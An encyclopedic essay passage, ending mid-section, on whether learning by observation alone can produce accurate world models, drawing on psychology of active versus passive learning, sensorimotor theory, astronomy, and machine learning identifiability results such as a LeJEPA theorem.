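# Whether learning by observation alone produces accurate world models

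## What the question asks

A world model is an internal model that a person, animal or machine uses to predict how its surroundings will change. A driver uses one to expect the car ahead to slow at a junction, and a program uses one to continue a film clip past its last frame. People learn a lot by watching, and engineers now train machine models on large collections of video. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that such videos often don't record the actions behind the events. Watching alone may not give people or machines an accurate model, because a learner could predict well and still be wrong about what its own actions would do, or about how the things it sees are positioned relative to its body.

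Observation-only learning is learning from data that the learner does not influence. Action-contingent feedback, by contrast, consists of observations that depend on what the learner has just done. Someone who nudges a cup and sees it slide receives action-contingent feedback, but a bystander watching the cup does not. The two people may see exactly the same thing, so the difference lies in how the data came about and may not appear in the data.

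Researchers disagree about what a model must do to count as a world model, and *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, calls the definition unsettled. NVIDIA applies the term to systems that learn how an environment changes and generate video of it, while other groups reserve it for models that take an action as input and predict what follows. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between broad and narrow definitions in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses an intermediate definition, under which a weather emulator or video generator can qualify without planning anything if its simulated futures stay coherent over long stretches, obey the relevant constraints and respond properly to interventions.

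On the narrow reading, a system that doesn't represent actions is not a world model, so the question would be answered by definition. The broad reading keeps it a question of fact, so it is the better starting point. Its risk is that people will mistake evidence that a model predicts well for evidence that it can guide action well. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the confusion in the field to this mistake.

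### Who counts as an observer

"Only watching" covers several situations, and they differ in what reaches the learner.

In the most limited case, the learner sees events with no record of the actions that caused them, as in most video. Wu and colleagues describe a video as a partial and lossy trace of the world that produced it, because the camera records only what is in view and different states of the world can produce the same image. A clip of cups sliding across a tray, for example, may not show the hand that tilted the tray. Some systems infer a variable, called a latent action, from the change between frames and use it in place of the unrecorded action. This variable is not guaranteed to correspond to a real action.

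An apprentice at a workbench has more information, because the apprentice sees both what the master does and what results. The counterpart in machine learning is a recording that pairs each camera image with the command the robot received at that moment. The apprentice may still not know the master's reasons. If the master strikes harder whenever the metal sounds dull, an apprentice who does not hear the difference will misjudge what hard blows do.

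A passenger's body moves and the scene changes accordingly, but someone else decides when and where to go. Experimenters recreate this situation with a yoked learner, which receives the data that another learner's actions produce. Ideally, the two learners differ only in control. Chrastil and Warren (2011), in *Active and passive contributions to spatial learning*, recall Appleyard's 1970 observation that bus passengers seemed to know only particular routes through a city, whereas bus drivers knew much more of its layout. This is weak evidence, because drivers also spend longer on the road and have every reason to pay attention.

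Children can draw different conclusions from the same events depending on whether they act or watch. Kushnir and Gopnik (2005), in *Young children infer causal strength from probabilities and interventions*, showed nineteen four-year-olds a box that seemed to light up and play music when a block touched it, though the experimenter controlled it with a hidden switch. When the experimenter tried each block twice, block A set off the box both times and block B never did. Each block then got one more try, and only B worked. Afterward, 63% of the children picked A as the better block when the experimenter had made these last tries, compared with 21% when the children had made them themselves.

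A second experiment, with 36 children aged four and six, suggests why. Children again leaned towards B after their own try, and only 33% said that A had more of the "special stuff" inside. But when they saw the experimenter flip a visible switch just as they put B down, 69% chose A. Kushnir and Gopnik tentatively conclude that children trust their own actions because these are less likely to coincide with some other cause. They think this risk is higher with other people's actions, and higher still with events that merely occur together. But trusting their own actions led the children to choose the block that had worked less often overall.

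### Degrees of activity

"Active" also has several meanings. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews the work of Held, a psychologist who in the 1950s and 1960s compared people and animals that moved themselves with others that an experimenter or an apparatus moved. Held studied self-produced movement, which the learner starts and controls. Bermejo and colleagues distinguish between starting a movement, controlling it while it is under way and monitoring how it goes, each of which comes in degrees. Attention complicates the definition further, because no experimenter can switch it off.

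Bermejo and colleagues give an example from their own laboratory. Blindfolded people practised reaching for a sound source, either by exploring freely or while an experimenter moved their arm in a sling. The free explorers ended up more precise, and the others varied a great deal. Afterwards, one person in the sling group said she had been practically asleep, while another had attended closely to how his arm moved, yet both counted as passive. They infer that the labels are relative. One condition can be more active than another within the same experiment, but it is risky to compare the "passive" groups of different laboratories.

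A similar distinction applies to the senses. Reafference is sensory change caused by one's own movement, and exafference is sensory change from any other cause. When a person turns their head, the image of the room moves across their eyes. The image may move in the same way when someone else spins the person's chair, but the brain can compare the image with its own movement command only in the first case.

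Chrastil and Warren further divide the activity involved in learning one's way around a place into motor commands, feedback from the muscles and inner ear, attention, decisions about the route, and mental manipulation of the layout. Experiments that separate these components have produced conflicting results. In a 1982 playhouse study by Hazen, young children who explored by themselves later found shortcuts better than children whose parents led or carried them. Being led was no better than being carried, which suggests that deciding mattered more than walking. *Effects of Enactment in Episodic Memory* describes a similar finding by Bakdash and colleagues. Adults exploring a virtual environment learned about as much by deciding without steering as by doing both, and much less by steering alone. But in 1997 Wilson and colleagues assigned the deciding and the key-pressing to different members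 of yoked groups and found no difference between those members. A keyboard or joystick supplies none of the leg and balance signals of walking, so the virtual studies are weak evidence about what moving one's own body contributes.

### Two meanings of "accurate"

A model can accurately predict what the learner will see next, what would follow if something were changed, or both. Yu and colleagues write these as two different probabilities. Let h be the history so far, o the observations to come, and A the action. The probability P(o | h) is the chance of seeing o after h when things run as they did in the data. The probability P(o | h, do(A=a)) is the chance of seeing o after h if something external sets the action to a, regardless of what would normally determine it. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention.

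Somebody who watches a level crossing from a window can learn to predict trains from the barrier, which comes down shortly before each one. As long as nobody tampers with the barrier, the watcher could predict every train correctly while wrongly believing that the barrier causes the trains to come. But if a mechanic lowered it by hand, the watcher would expect a train and none would come.

An accurate world model also does not guarantee accurate predictions. Someone who knows exactly what each move does to a chess position may still predict the next position badly, because they may have no idea which move the player will choose.

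Under both meanings, an accurate world model must do more than produce a convincing picture. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, in which neighbouring frames of a generated video agree, from world consistency, in which some possible course of events could have produced the whole video. If the furniture in a room changes places between two visits, the video may look smooth from frame to frame but show a room that could not exist. A film with a hard cut lacks that smoothness but can still show an ordinary world.

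Watching can sometimes yield more than predictive accuracy. If a recording contains everything that influenced the actor's choices, and enough examples of each action, what followed an action in the data is also what would follow if someone set that action. *Observing and intervening* describes theories of human causal reasoning in which people, too, can predict the results of interventions from passive observation.

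### An example: looking through a prism

Suppose a person puts on spectacles with 20-dioptre prisms, which shift everything to the right, and sits watching a marble roll across a table. A prism of one dioptre displaces light by 1 cm at a distance of 1 m, so these prisms displace it by 20 cm at that distance, an angle of about 11 degrees. At 60 cm, a comfortable reach, the displacement is 12 cm.

Write θ for the marble's true direction and s for the direction in which the person sees it, so that s = θ + 11°. If the marble moves 3 degrees to the left in the next second, its true direction becomes θ − 3° and its seen direction becomes s − 3°. The 11 degrees drop out. Any forecast of where the marble will next appear succeeds just as it would without the spectacles, and the same goes for forecasts of when two marbles will collide. A viewer who believes that there is no shift and a viewer who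 knows of it make identical predictions within vision, so no amount of marble-watching favours one belief over the other. (A real prism also bends straight edges slightly and fringes them with colour, which might give a hint to someone who knows how the room ought to look. The example concerns a pure shift.)

Suppose the person now reaches for a cup that is straight ahead, with their arm hidden under a cloth. They see the cup 11 degrees to the right, reach there, and close their hand on air 12 cm from the cup. Without the cloth, they would also see the miss, because the prism shifts the hand and the cup equally, so the gap between them remains.

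The error can also show without a reach. A hand resting on the table 60 cm away looks as if it is 12 cm to the right of where it feels. If somebody else pushed the cup against the motionless hand, touch would also disagree with sight. The error therefore shows as soon as vision can be compared with another source of information about place, whether that is touch, felt limb position or the result of a reach, and only the reach requires the person to act. Experimenters have tested whether such a mismatch is enough to correct the error in adults wearing prisms.

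### Four kinds of error

The prism produces one of several kinds of error, which need different remedies. The four names below are a working classification and are not standard terms in the literature.

A calibration error is a constant mismatch between two senses, or between a sense and the body. The prism causes one, and strong new glasses cause a milder one on the first day, when the wearer's foot meets the stair a little earlier or later than the wearer expects. Looking at the stairs longer from a chair will not correct the error, but comparing where a stair appears to be with where the foot meets it will.

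A confounding error is mistaking a correlation between two things for a causal effect when a hidden variable causes both. For example, a timer in a flat might turn on the hall lamp and, a moment later, the boiler. A lodger who has seen the lamp come on every evening before the radiators warm may switch the lamp on at noon to get heat. Either learning about the timer or trying the switch would correct the mistake.

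A coverage error is a wrong belief about situations or actions that never occur in the data. Someone who watches competent cooks for years will not see what water does to burning oil, because competent cooks never pour water on it. If they have seen water put out other fires, they may well expect it to put out an oil fire too. The remedy is data on the missing case, which in this example is safer to get from someone else's experience than by trying it.

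A neglect error occurs when a model ignores a detail that matters for action because the detail adds little to its training score. Similarly, a visitor may know a friend's front door well by sight but not know that the key turns only after a slight pull. The pull is almost invisible, but the door won't open without it. Machine models face the same difficulty whenever their training rewards a close match to the whole picture. Yu and colleagues cite an established finding from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward, that how well a model predicts the next step often has no correlation with how useful it is for control.

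These kinds of mistake can overlap. The lodger's mistake is partly one of coverage, because observing a single noon when someone else had switched on the lamp would have revealed it.

Answers fall into three views. The first is that a learner must act, because only its own movement can show it how its actions and sensations are related. The second is that observation can be enough, because movement matters only for the information it provides, and the learner can get that information in other ways. The third is that the answer depends on what the data can determine. On this view, observation is enough for the parts of a world model that are identified, meaning that all models consistent with the available data and stated assumptions agree on them.

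## The view that a learner must act

Someone wearing prism spectacles can watch marbles all day without discovering that the spectacles shift the image, but may discover it by reaching once for a cup. Those who hold that a learner must act consider this case typical, because they think an accurate world model largely has to capture how sensation changes with movement.

### Telling one's own effects apart

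The view began with the reafference principle, which the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950 to explain how an animal distinguishes the sensory changes it causes from those it does not. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict the sensory change that the movement should produce. It then compares this prediction with the actual sensory input. If a person turns their eyes 10 degrees to the right in a motionless room, the image should shift 10 degrees to the left. If it does, the room looks still. If the image shifts 13 degrees, the extra 3 degrees must come from something moving in the room.

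Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested the idea on drone flies. Inside a rotating striped drum, a drone fly turns with the stripes. It can also turn on its own, although the stripes then sweep across its eyes much as they do when the drum rotates. To find out whether the fly switches off its stripe-following reflex while it moves, the researchers twisted a fly's head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, so that the stripes crossed its eyes in reverse. With the reflex off, the reversal should not have affected the fly's own movements. But the fly went round in circles, as if each turn produced the opposite of the change it predicted and every correction made the mismatch worse.

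The principle describes how an animal uses a prediction, but not how the animal acquired it or could replace it when its body or senses change.

### Held's stored pairings

Held proposed an answer in 1961. As Bermejo and colleagues describe it, he placed a component called Correlation Storage before the comparison. It stores each motor command with the reafference that follows. The next time the same command goes out, the component retrieves the stored reafference, which serves as the prediction.

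Suppose a certain command has always brought the hand into view straight ahead. Through the 11-degree prism, the same command brings the hand into view 11 degrees to the right, and the store adds a second pair linking the command to this new position. For a while the command can retrieve either position, so the person's movements become variable and inaccurate. Recent pairs gradually gain weight until the new one dominates. When the prism comes off, the new pair is wrong, and the person errs in the opposite direction for a time.

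If an experimenter moves the person's arm instead, the person sees the hand move just as before, but the brain has sent no command to pair with that movement. Held concluded that only an organism that takes account of its own motor signals can separate the effect of the prism from the effects of moving objects and of being moved. He used the same mechanism to explain how the young develop coordination and how they maintain it later in life. The mechanism requires surroundings stable enough for each movement to have its own characteristic result.

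The store matches signals by their timing alone. Held thought this a merit, because a model that gives the brain an inner intelligence to pick out useful information assumes what it should explain. The store also does not depend on who chose the command. An animal cannot receive another animal's motor commands, so on Held's theory it must move itself to fill the store. Engineers, however, can copy a robot's log of commands into a second machine, whose store would fill just as well. Critics also pointed out that Held's account left out the felt position of the hand, which differs from its seen position no matter who moves the arm.

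### Perceiving as a skill

Kevin O'Regan, a psychologist, and Alva Noë, a philosopher, went further in 2001 and argued that seeing is exploring the world with a practised grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, which they defined as "the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions". For example, the projection of a straight horizontal line on the retina stays straight as the eye moves along the line, but bends into an arc when the eye looks above or below it. Someone who has mastered such rules sees a straight line throughout. The theory explains the softness of a sponge in the same way, as the relation between how hard a person squeezes it and how much it resists.

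In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) found that researchers had used "sensorimotor contingency" to mean several different things, and offered four definitions. Here, s is the state of the senses and m is the motor command.

The sensorimotor environment, s = g(m), is the set of sensory results s of every possible command m for a given body in given surroundings, including commands the agent would not actually give. For a sponge between finger and thumb, it includes the facts that pressure rises as the grip closes and disappears when the fingers are further apart than the sponge is wide.

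The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths that the agent actually follows when its senses affect its internal state, which in turn determines m. A person might squeeze until the resistance reaches a certain level, let go, and squeeze again. No one could deduce this rhythm from g alone.

A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern within the habitat that serves a task. For example, if the person always stops squeezing at the same resistance, the distance the fingers travel distinguishes soft sponges from hard ones. A sensorimotor strategy organises such patterns by a standard such as speed or accuracy. A worker with thousands of sponges to sort may squeeze each one only once to save time.

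Buhrmann and colleagues illustrated the differences with a simulated agent that moved along a line and had a single distance sensor. It had to approach narrow bumps and avoid wide ones. The bumps varied in height and position, so the agent could not tell them apart from a single reading. It solved the task by rocking back and forth on narrow bumps, edging towards the peak, and moving off wide ones. A chart of what the sensor would register at every position and speed did not explain this behaviour, which also depended on the agent's internal dynamics.

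Under these definitions, a learner could pick up some contingencies from someone else but not others. The sensorimotor environment is the same whoever chooses the movements, so a complete enough record of another agent with the same body would contain it. The habitat varies with the agent, so that record would show the other agent's habitat instead of the learner's. The argument for acting is therefore stronger for skills than for the bare effects of movements, although most examples in the literature concern those effects.

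The view is also stronger for skills because of how people improve them. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, acknowledge that sensorimotor theory has done little to explain how an agent changes its skills, and they draw on the psychologist Jean Piaget for an explanation. Bermejo and colleagues, who defend a similar position, add that a learner's activity supplies the standard of success. A person needs an aim, such as grasping a cup, to tell that a reach has failed and needs correcting.

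### A cause of learning, or part of perceiving

People who say that perception needs action may mean that action helps cause perception or that it is part of perceiving, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Piano lessons, for example, help cause piano-playing, while pressing the keys is part of it. Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three positions. The psychologist James Gibson thought that movement helps learning but isn't necessary for it. His wife Eleanor Gibson, also a psychologist, came to believe that it is a necessary cause. Di Paolo and, on many readings, Noë hold that movement is constitutive, meaning that it is an inseparable part of perceiving or of learning to perceive.

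In his 2005 review of Noë's book *Action in Perception*, the philosopher Ned Block objected that experiments in which movement alters what people perceive show that movement affects experience, but not that movement or knowledge of its effects is part of experience itself. He argued that experience might consist entirely of brain activity.

Kenneth Aizawa, another philosopher, added a counterexample in 2007. Some people have stayed awake under drugs that paralyse every voluntary muscle and later described what they heard and felt. If moving were part of perceiving, they would have perceived nothing. Defenders reply that the theory requires a grasp of how sensations would change if one moved, which a paralysed adult still has from years of moving. Bermejo and colleagues also count shifts of attention as activity, and point to people with locked-in syndrome, who can move almost no muscles yet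 learn to operate a computer through a brain interface.

The reply about retained knowledge answers Aizawa's example. But if unused knowledge is enough for perceiving, defenders need a separate argument that this knowledge can come only from the perceiver's own movements. The paralysed patients cannot settle whether it can come from elsewhere, because all of them had moved before. For the same reason, they are not evidence against the claim that acting is a necessary cause of learning.

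Andy Clark, who is sympathetic to much of the action-based approach, worried that O'Regan and Noë had tied experience too tightly to the details of movement. On their view, two people whose eyes move slightly differently would have to see slightly differently. Clark drew on evidence that the brain guides fine movements partly independently of visual awareness. D.F., a patient with brain damage, could post a card through a slot whose orientation she could not report. Clark concluded that conscious seeing depends on information suited to choosing and planning actions, which is less detailed than the information that controls the movements. O'Regan and Noë can partly answer this, because they already required a perceiver to combine mastery of the contingencies with reasoning and the guidance of action. A defender could also tie experience to Buhrmann's coordinations, which can be the same even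 when two people's eye movements differ.

Few experiments have separated the causal claim from the constitutive one, because passive participants usually have different sensations from active ones as well as less control. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) used a sliding bar to link 35 pairs of blindfolded people, so that one person's movements also moved the other's hand and both felt the same vibrations from a distance sensor. Participants judged which of two objects was wider, and the results did not support the constitutive claim. But the study was a pilot, and several participants said they had solved the task without perceiving anything spatial.

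The constitutive dispute is mostly about experience. The causal claim matters more for the accuracy of world models, because a model can be right or wrong about the effects of an action regardless of how the constitutive dispute is resolved. Two mathematical arguments are relevant to the causal claim.

### Finding the dimension of space

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) asked in *Is There Something Out There?* how an organism that knows nothing about its own body could find out that it lives in space. Their method develops an idea that Henri Poincaré published in 1895. When an object moves one metre away, it looks smaller, but the observer can restore the original view by walking one metre forward. Walking cannot undo other changes, such as a lamp turning from white to red. Poincaré proposed that the notion of space comes from the changes an observer can cancel by moving.

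To count them, let p be the number of independent ways in which the sensory input can vary when only the body moves, e the number when only the surroundings change, and b the number when both do. Then

d = p + e − b

where d is the number of independent changes that either the body or the surroundings can produce. Adding p to e counts these changes twice, and taking away b leaves them counted once.

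For example, an eye that can slide along a rail and lower its lid gives p = 2. A lamp in front of it that can slide along a parallel rail and change colour gives e = 2. When everything varies at once, the eye's input depends on the lid, the lamp's colour and the lamp's position relative to the eye, so b = 3. Then d = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is the correct number of dimensions for a world that consists of a line.

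In a companion paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tried the method on a virtual rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. The program received 300 signals that mixed the readings of all the sensors, and sent out 300 motor signals without any information about what they did. Sixteen quantities controlled the head, but the pupil and eyelids of each eye mattered only through the light they let in together, so the program found p = 14. Nine lights, each free to move in three dimensions, gave e = 27. With b = 35, the formula yields 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. This matches the six ways a rigid object can move in three-dimensional space, which are shifting along three axes and turning about three.

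However, d alone does not show what kind of space an agent is in. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could turn but not travel, facing three lights that moved on a sphere around it. The simulated space had three dimensions, as before, and d came to 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. A creature that slides and turns on a flat floor would also get d = 3, from two directions of sliding and one of turning. To tell the cases apart, an agent must learn how its movements combine, for instance whether their order matters.

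The formula also counts cancellations unrelated to place. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a program based on the 2003 method, gives the example of a light that doubles in brightness while the organism half-closes its eyes. If the lights could vary this way, d would rise without any new dimension of space.

Measuring p, e and b is difficult. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the standard linear method worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree but became less accurate as the movements grew. In its first trial, a non-linear method never estimated p or b correctly. They traced this failure to unevenly spread data and proposed that the agent adjust its movements to spread the data more evenly.

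The argument does show that the learner needs to know when its body moved. A learner that cannot sort its sensory changes by whether its body moved can measure only b. The rat's b of 35 fits its actual values of 14 and 27, which give d = 6, but it would also fit 14 and 21, which give d = 0. The argument does not require the learner to choose the movements. The rat's motor commands were random, and a second program with a record of the same commands and sensations would have reached the same answer. Both programs would also have depended on the experimenters, who held the lights still while the head moved and held the command fixed while the lights moved.

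### What still images leave open

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, offer a proof about images. A symmetry, in their sense, is a reversible transformation that changes some features of the world and leaves others alone, as a step to the left changes an object's horizontal position but not its height. They ask for an internal representation on which each symmetry acts as it acts on the world. If f turns a world state w into its representation and g is a symmetry, then

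f(g · w) = g · f(w)

In words, transforming the world and then representing it must give the same result as representing it and then transforming the representation.

Suppose an agent can change colour by pressing a button. In one world, the button takes it from red to green to blue and back to red. In another, the button takes it from red to blue to green and back to red. Both worlds contain the same three states, so they can produce the same collection of still images. A representation that correctly predicts the button's effect in the first world will be wrong in the second, and no number of still images can show which world the agent is in.

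The theorem generalises this example and gives a minimum number of rival worlds, n × c! − 1, where n is the number of symmetries and c is the smallest number of values that any feature can take. For one button and three colours the formula gives five, which is too many. The six ways to list three colours describe only two different cycles, each from three starting points, so there is only one rival, though one is enough for the argument.

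Caselles-Dupré and colleagues ran a simulation in which a disc moved left, right, up and down on a surface whose opposite edges joined. A network that saw only still images learned to represent the disc's position, but not how the four moves would change it. A second network, trained on transitions made up of an image, an action and the next image, learned what the moves did, including the jump from one edge to the opposite one.

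The title of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' paper suggests that a learner must act, but their proof supports the narrower claim that it needs more than still images. They define "interaction" as the use of transitions, which another agent could have recorded. The theorem concerns unordered images, so it does not apply to video. A film of someone pressing the colour button would reveal the order of the colours. If a second button reversed the cycle, though, red would sometimes turn green and sometimes blue, and the viewer would need a record of the presses to know why. The theorem also requires actions to correspond to symmetries, which excludes irreversible ones such as eating an item. The argument about space likewise requires information about actions but not control over them.

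### The era of experience

The best-known recent statement of the view in machine learning is "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They argue that the most useful human data will soon be used up, and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over long periods instead of short exchanges, and to be rewarded based on those consequences. For example, an agent would learn more about a cake recipe from someone who baked the cake and reported how it tasted than from someone who rated the recipe after reading it.

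Silver and Sutton's strongest argument is that an agent trained to imitate people inherits their mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from thousands of years ago might have explained physical events by the intentions of spirits, and more text from the same period would have reinforced that explanation. To overturn it, the agent would have had to make predictions, try things and see what happened. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that agents should build world models that predict the consequences of their actions, and correct those models as the results come in.

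Silver and Sutton's example of success is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated about a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This setting is favourable because reliable results are easy to get from a proof checker, which is seldom true of experiments in a kitchen or a hospital. AlphaProof also learned from human examples first, and its later gains could have come from the number and novelty of the new proofs, whoever produced them. Testing this would require giving a yoked system the same proofs and results without letting it choose what to try, and Silver and Sutton report no such comparison.

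## The view that observation can be enough

The psychologists James Gibson and Irving Rock, two of Held's opponents in the 1960s, thought that movement matters only for the information it makes available. In a 1966 passage that Bermejo and colleagues quote, Rock wrote that movement is important because it lets people register certain kinds of information, "not because movement *per se* is necessary". On this view, a yoked copy of AlphaProof would be expected to learn as much as the original.

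### What a passenger can learn

Gibson thought that perceivers pick up invariants, features of the incoming light that stay the same while the rest changes. For example, when a person approaches a telegraph pole across flat ground, the pole's image grows, but the horizon always crosses the pole at the person's eye height. A passenger in a cart gets the same invariant as someone on foot.

Gibson (1967) applied this idea to distorting spectacles in an unpublished manuscript, *Note on the Interpretation of Experiments Concerned with Perceptual Adaptation*. The distorted shape of the view at any one moment carries information about the spectacles, while whatever stays constant as the shape changes carries information about the world. The wearer's head has to move for the wearer to distinguish the two. Gibson allowed that voluntary head movements might help by directing attention, but thought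 that "passive movements should be sufficient".

In 1967 Mack, then Rock's research associate, spelled out how the argument applies to prisms that tilt everything a person sees, in *The role of movement in perceptual adaptation to a tilted retinal image*. Through such prisms, the vertical edge of a door looks slanted. If someone lowers the wearer straight down, the door's edge slides only along its own length, whereas a truly slanted edge would drift sideways out of view. The wearer can therefore infer that the edge is vertical and that the prisms cause the slant. They don't have to start the movement themselves, but they must know its direction. If they believed they were sinking along a slanted path, they would have no reason to doubt that the door was slanted.

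This shows that the information exists. In another unpublished manuscript, *Outline of Present Evidence for a Stimulus-Information Theory* (1963), Gibson also required evidence that people can register it. Mack looked for that evidence by testing sixteen students who wore prisms that tilted their view by 40 degrees. In one session, each student spent half an hour pushing a cart along the laboratory's corridors. In another, they stood on the cart while the experimenter pushed and steered. After each session, they took off the prisms and tried to set a glowing rod upright in the dark. Their settings had shifted by an average of 3.6 degrees after walking and 3.7 degrees after riding. Ten of the students also sat still at the end of a corridor for the same length of time, and their settings shifted by only 1.1 degrees.

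Held and a colleague had found a clear advantage for active movement in a similar experiment, and Mack could not explain the discrepancy. Sitting always came last in Mack's experiment, and the students' shifts were almost always largest in their first session, so the order may partly explain why sitting produced smaller shifts. It can't explain why riding did as well as walking, because half the students rode first.

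A passenger still has more information than a spectator. The passenger can feel the direction of travel through the inner ear and the soles of the feet, and Mack's argument depends on knowing that direction. A viewer of a film shot from the cart would see the same edges move in the same way, but might not know whether the camera had moved straight ahead or at an angle.

Gibson also had doubts about what "passive" meant. In the unpublished *On Exploratory vs. Performatory Manipulation* (1963), he complained that Held should have contrasted intended with unintended movement rather than active with passive movement. He thought that intending to explore would produce adaptation, as would intending to achieve something. This is hard to reconcile with his later remark about passive movements, unless a passenger who looks around on purpose counts as exploring. Mack's riders bit on a bar that kept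 their heads still, so they could explore only with their eyes.

### Astronomy

Astronomers could not experiment on planets, so they had to learn by observation, and they still built one of the most accurate models in science. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on his first night of looking. Engineers later used the same mechanics to guide spacecraft, although it had been developed without any observations of spacecraft in flight.

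But progress was slow. In about AD 150, Ptolemy set out his geocentric model, in which the Sun and planets circle a stationary Earth. Astronomers relied on it for some 1,400 years, until well after Copernicus published his Sun-centred alternative in 1543. It predicted the planets' positions well enough for most purposes at the time.

Even perfect records of those positions would not have shown that the Earth moves. Let p be a planet's position relative to the Sun, and e the Earth's. Seen from the Earth, the planet lies at p − e and the Sun at −e. In the 1580s Tycho Brahe proposed that the Sun circles a stationary Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. His arrangement puts the Sun at −e and the planet at −e + p, where Copernicus's does. Galileo's observation in 1610 that Venus goes through a full set of phases was evidence against Ptolemy's system but not against Tycho's.

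A different kind of observation separated the two models. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, and Friedrich Bessel measured such a shift in 1838. By then Newton's physics had long since persuaded astronomers that the Earth moves. Bessel could measure the shift because the Earth had carried him some 300 million kilometres from one side of its orbit to the other, much as the cart carried Mack's students.

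Astronomy is a favourable case for learning by observation because the planets repeat their motions and nobody steers them in response to events. But Newton based his theory on experiments with pendulums and colliding balls as well as observations of the sky. When NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, scientists could use orbital mechanics to predict how any given push would change the asteroid's path, but they did not know beforehand how much extra push the flying debris would add.

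### Recovering what the data hide

Machine learning has a problem similar to the astronomers'. A film of a robot arm contains thousands of pixels per frame, but two joint angles may determine them all. If z is the hidden variables, x is what the learner observes, and g is the process that produces x from z, then x = g(z). The learner is given only x and has to work out z without knowing g.

Unordered observations are generally not enough to identify hidden variables when g is nonlinear, unless the learner has further assumptions or extra structure in the data. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives this summary of two classic results, one by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) and the other by Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019).

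A flat, round cloud of points, densest in the middle, illustrates why. If we rotate each point about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre, straight lines through the centre become spirals, but every point stays at the same distance from the centre and the cloud looks the same. A learner that sees only the cloud cannot tell whether the points have been rotated.

The order of observations in time can reveal the twist. Suppose each point wanders in small steps. In the twisted version, a small step outwards also swings the point around the centre, so successive positions are further apart on average. A learner can therefore undo the twist by looking for the description in which successive positions are closest together, provided the hidden variables change gradually.

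### The LeJEPA theorem

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) makes this view precise. LeJEPA is a training method from the family of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which compare compact internal descriptions of observations instead of predicting every pixel. A network converts each observation into a short list of numbers, called its representation. Training pulls the representations of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a film, towards each other. The network could achieve this by giving every frame the same numbers. To prevent this, training also requires the representations as a whole to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which forms a round cloud of fixed width.

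The theorem assumes a world with N hidden variables that are Gaussian and independent of one another. From one moment to the next, each changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z′ is the new value, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value carries over. Every variable has the same ρ, and the rule stays the same over time. The observations must also contain enough information to recover z, and the representation must have exactly N numbers.

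Under these assumptions, training reaches its best possible score only if

h(z) = Qz

where h(z) is the representation of the hidden state z, and Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is the sense in which Klindt and colleagues call the hidden variables linearly identifiable. For the robot arm, one learned number might be 0.8 times the shoulder angle plus 0.6 times the wrist angle, and the other −0.6 times the shoulder angle plus 0.8 times the wrist angle. Neither is a joint angle, but a fixed linear formula turns the pair back into the two angles, and distances between positions of the arm come out right.

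The proof compares how quickly different features of z lose their correlation with past values. If ρ is 0.9, z has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The correlation is 0.9² = 0.81 for the quadratic feature z² − 1 and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the cubic feature z³ − 3z. Any nonlinear function of z contains some of these faster-fading features. A function with half its variance from z and half from the quadratic feature, for example, has a correlation of 0.855. Only a linear function reaches 0.9, so training that rewards agreement between successive moments favours it.

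In simulations that met the assumptions, with a network built to match the scrambling process, LeJEPA recovered up to 4,096 hidden variables almost perfectly. But a second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the guarantee holds only for those with Gaussian variables. A third theorem, which also assumes a Gaussian world, bounds the error when training falls slightly short of its best score. Klindt and colleagues argue that many quantities that matter for a task are sums of smaller influences and so tend towards a Gaussian distribution, though they acknowledge that this is an argument and not evidence.

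### Random and purposeful movement

Klindt and colleagues then tried the method on Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. They trained networks on 100,000 pairs of images at a time. For the random-walk data, they drew pairs of joint angles from the equation above, as if each joint wandered at random around a central position, and rendered them as images. For the goal-directed data, they took joint angles from recordings of a trained program controlling the arm. In both cases the networks received only images, with no record of the motor commands.

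They scored the results by R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a linear formula can predict from another. A perfect score is 1. The random-walk data gave an R² of 0.95 when ρ was 0.9 or higher. With the goal-directed data, the R² for predicting the representation from the joint angles never exceeded 0.5.

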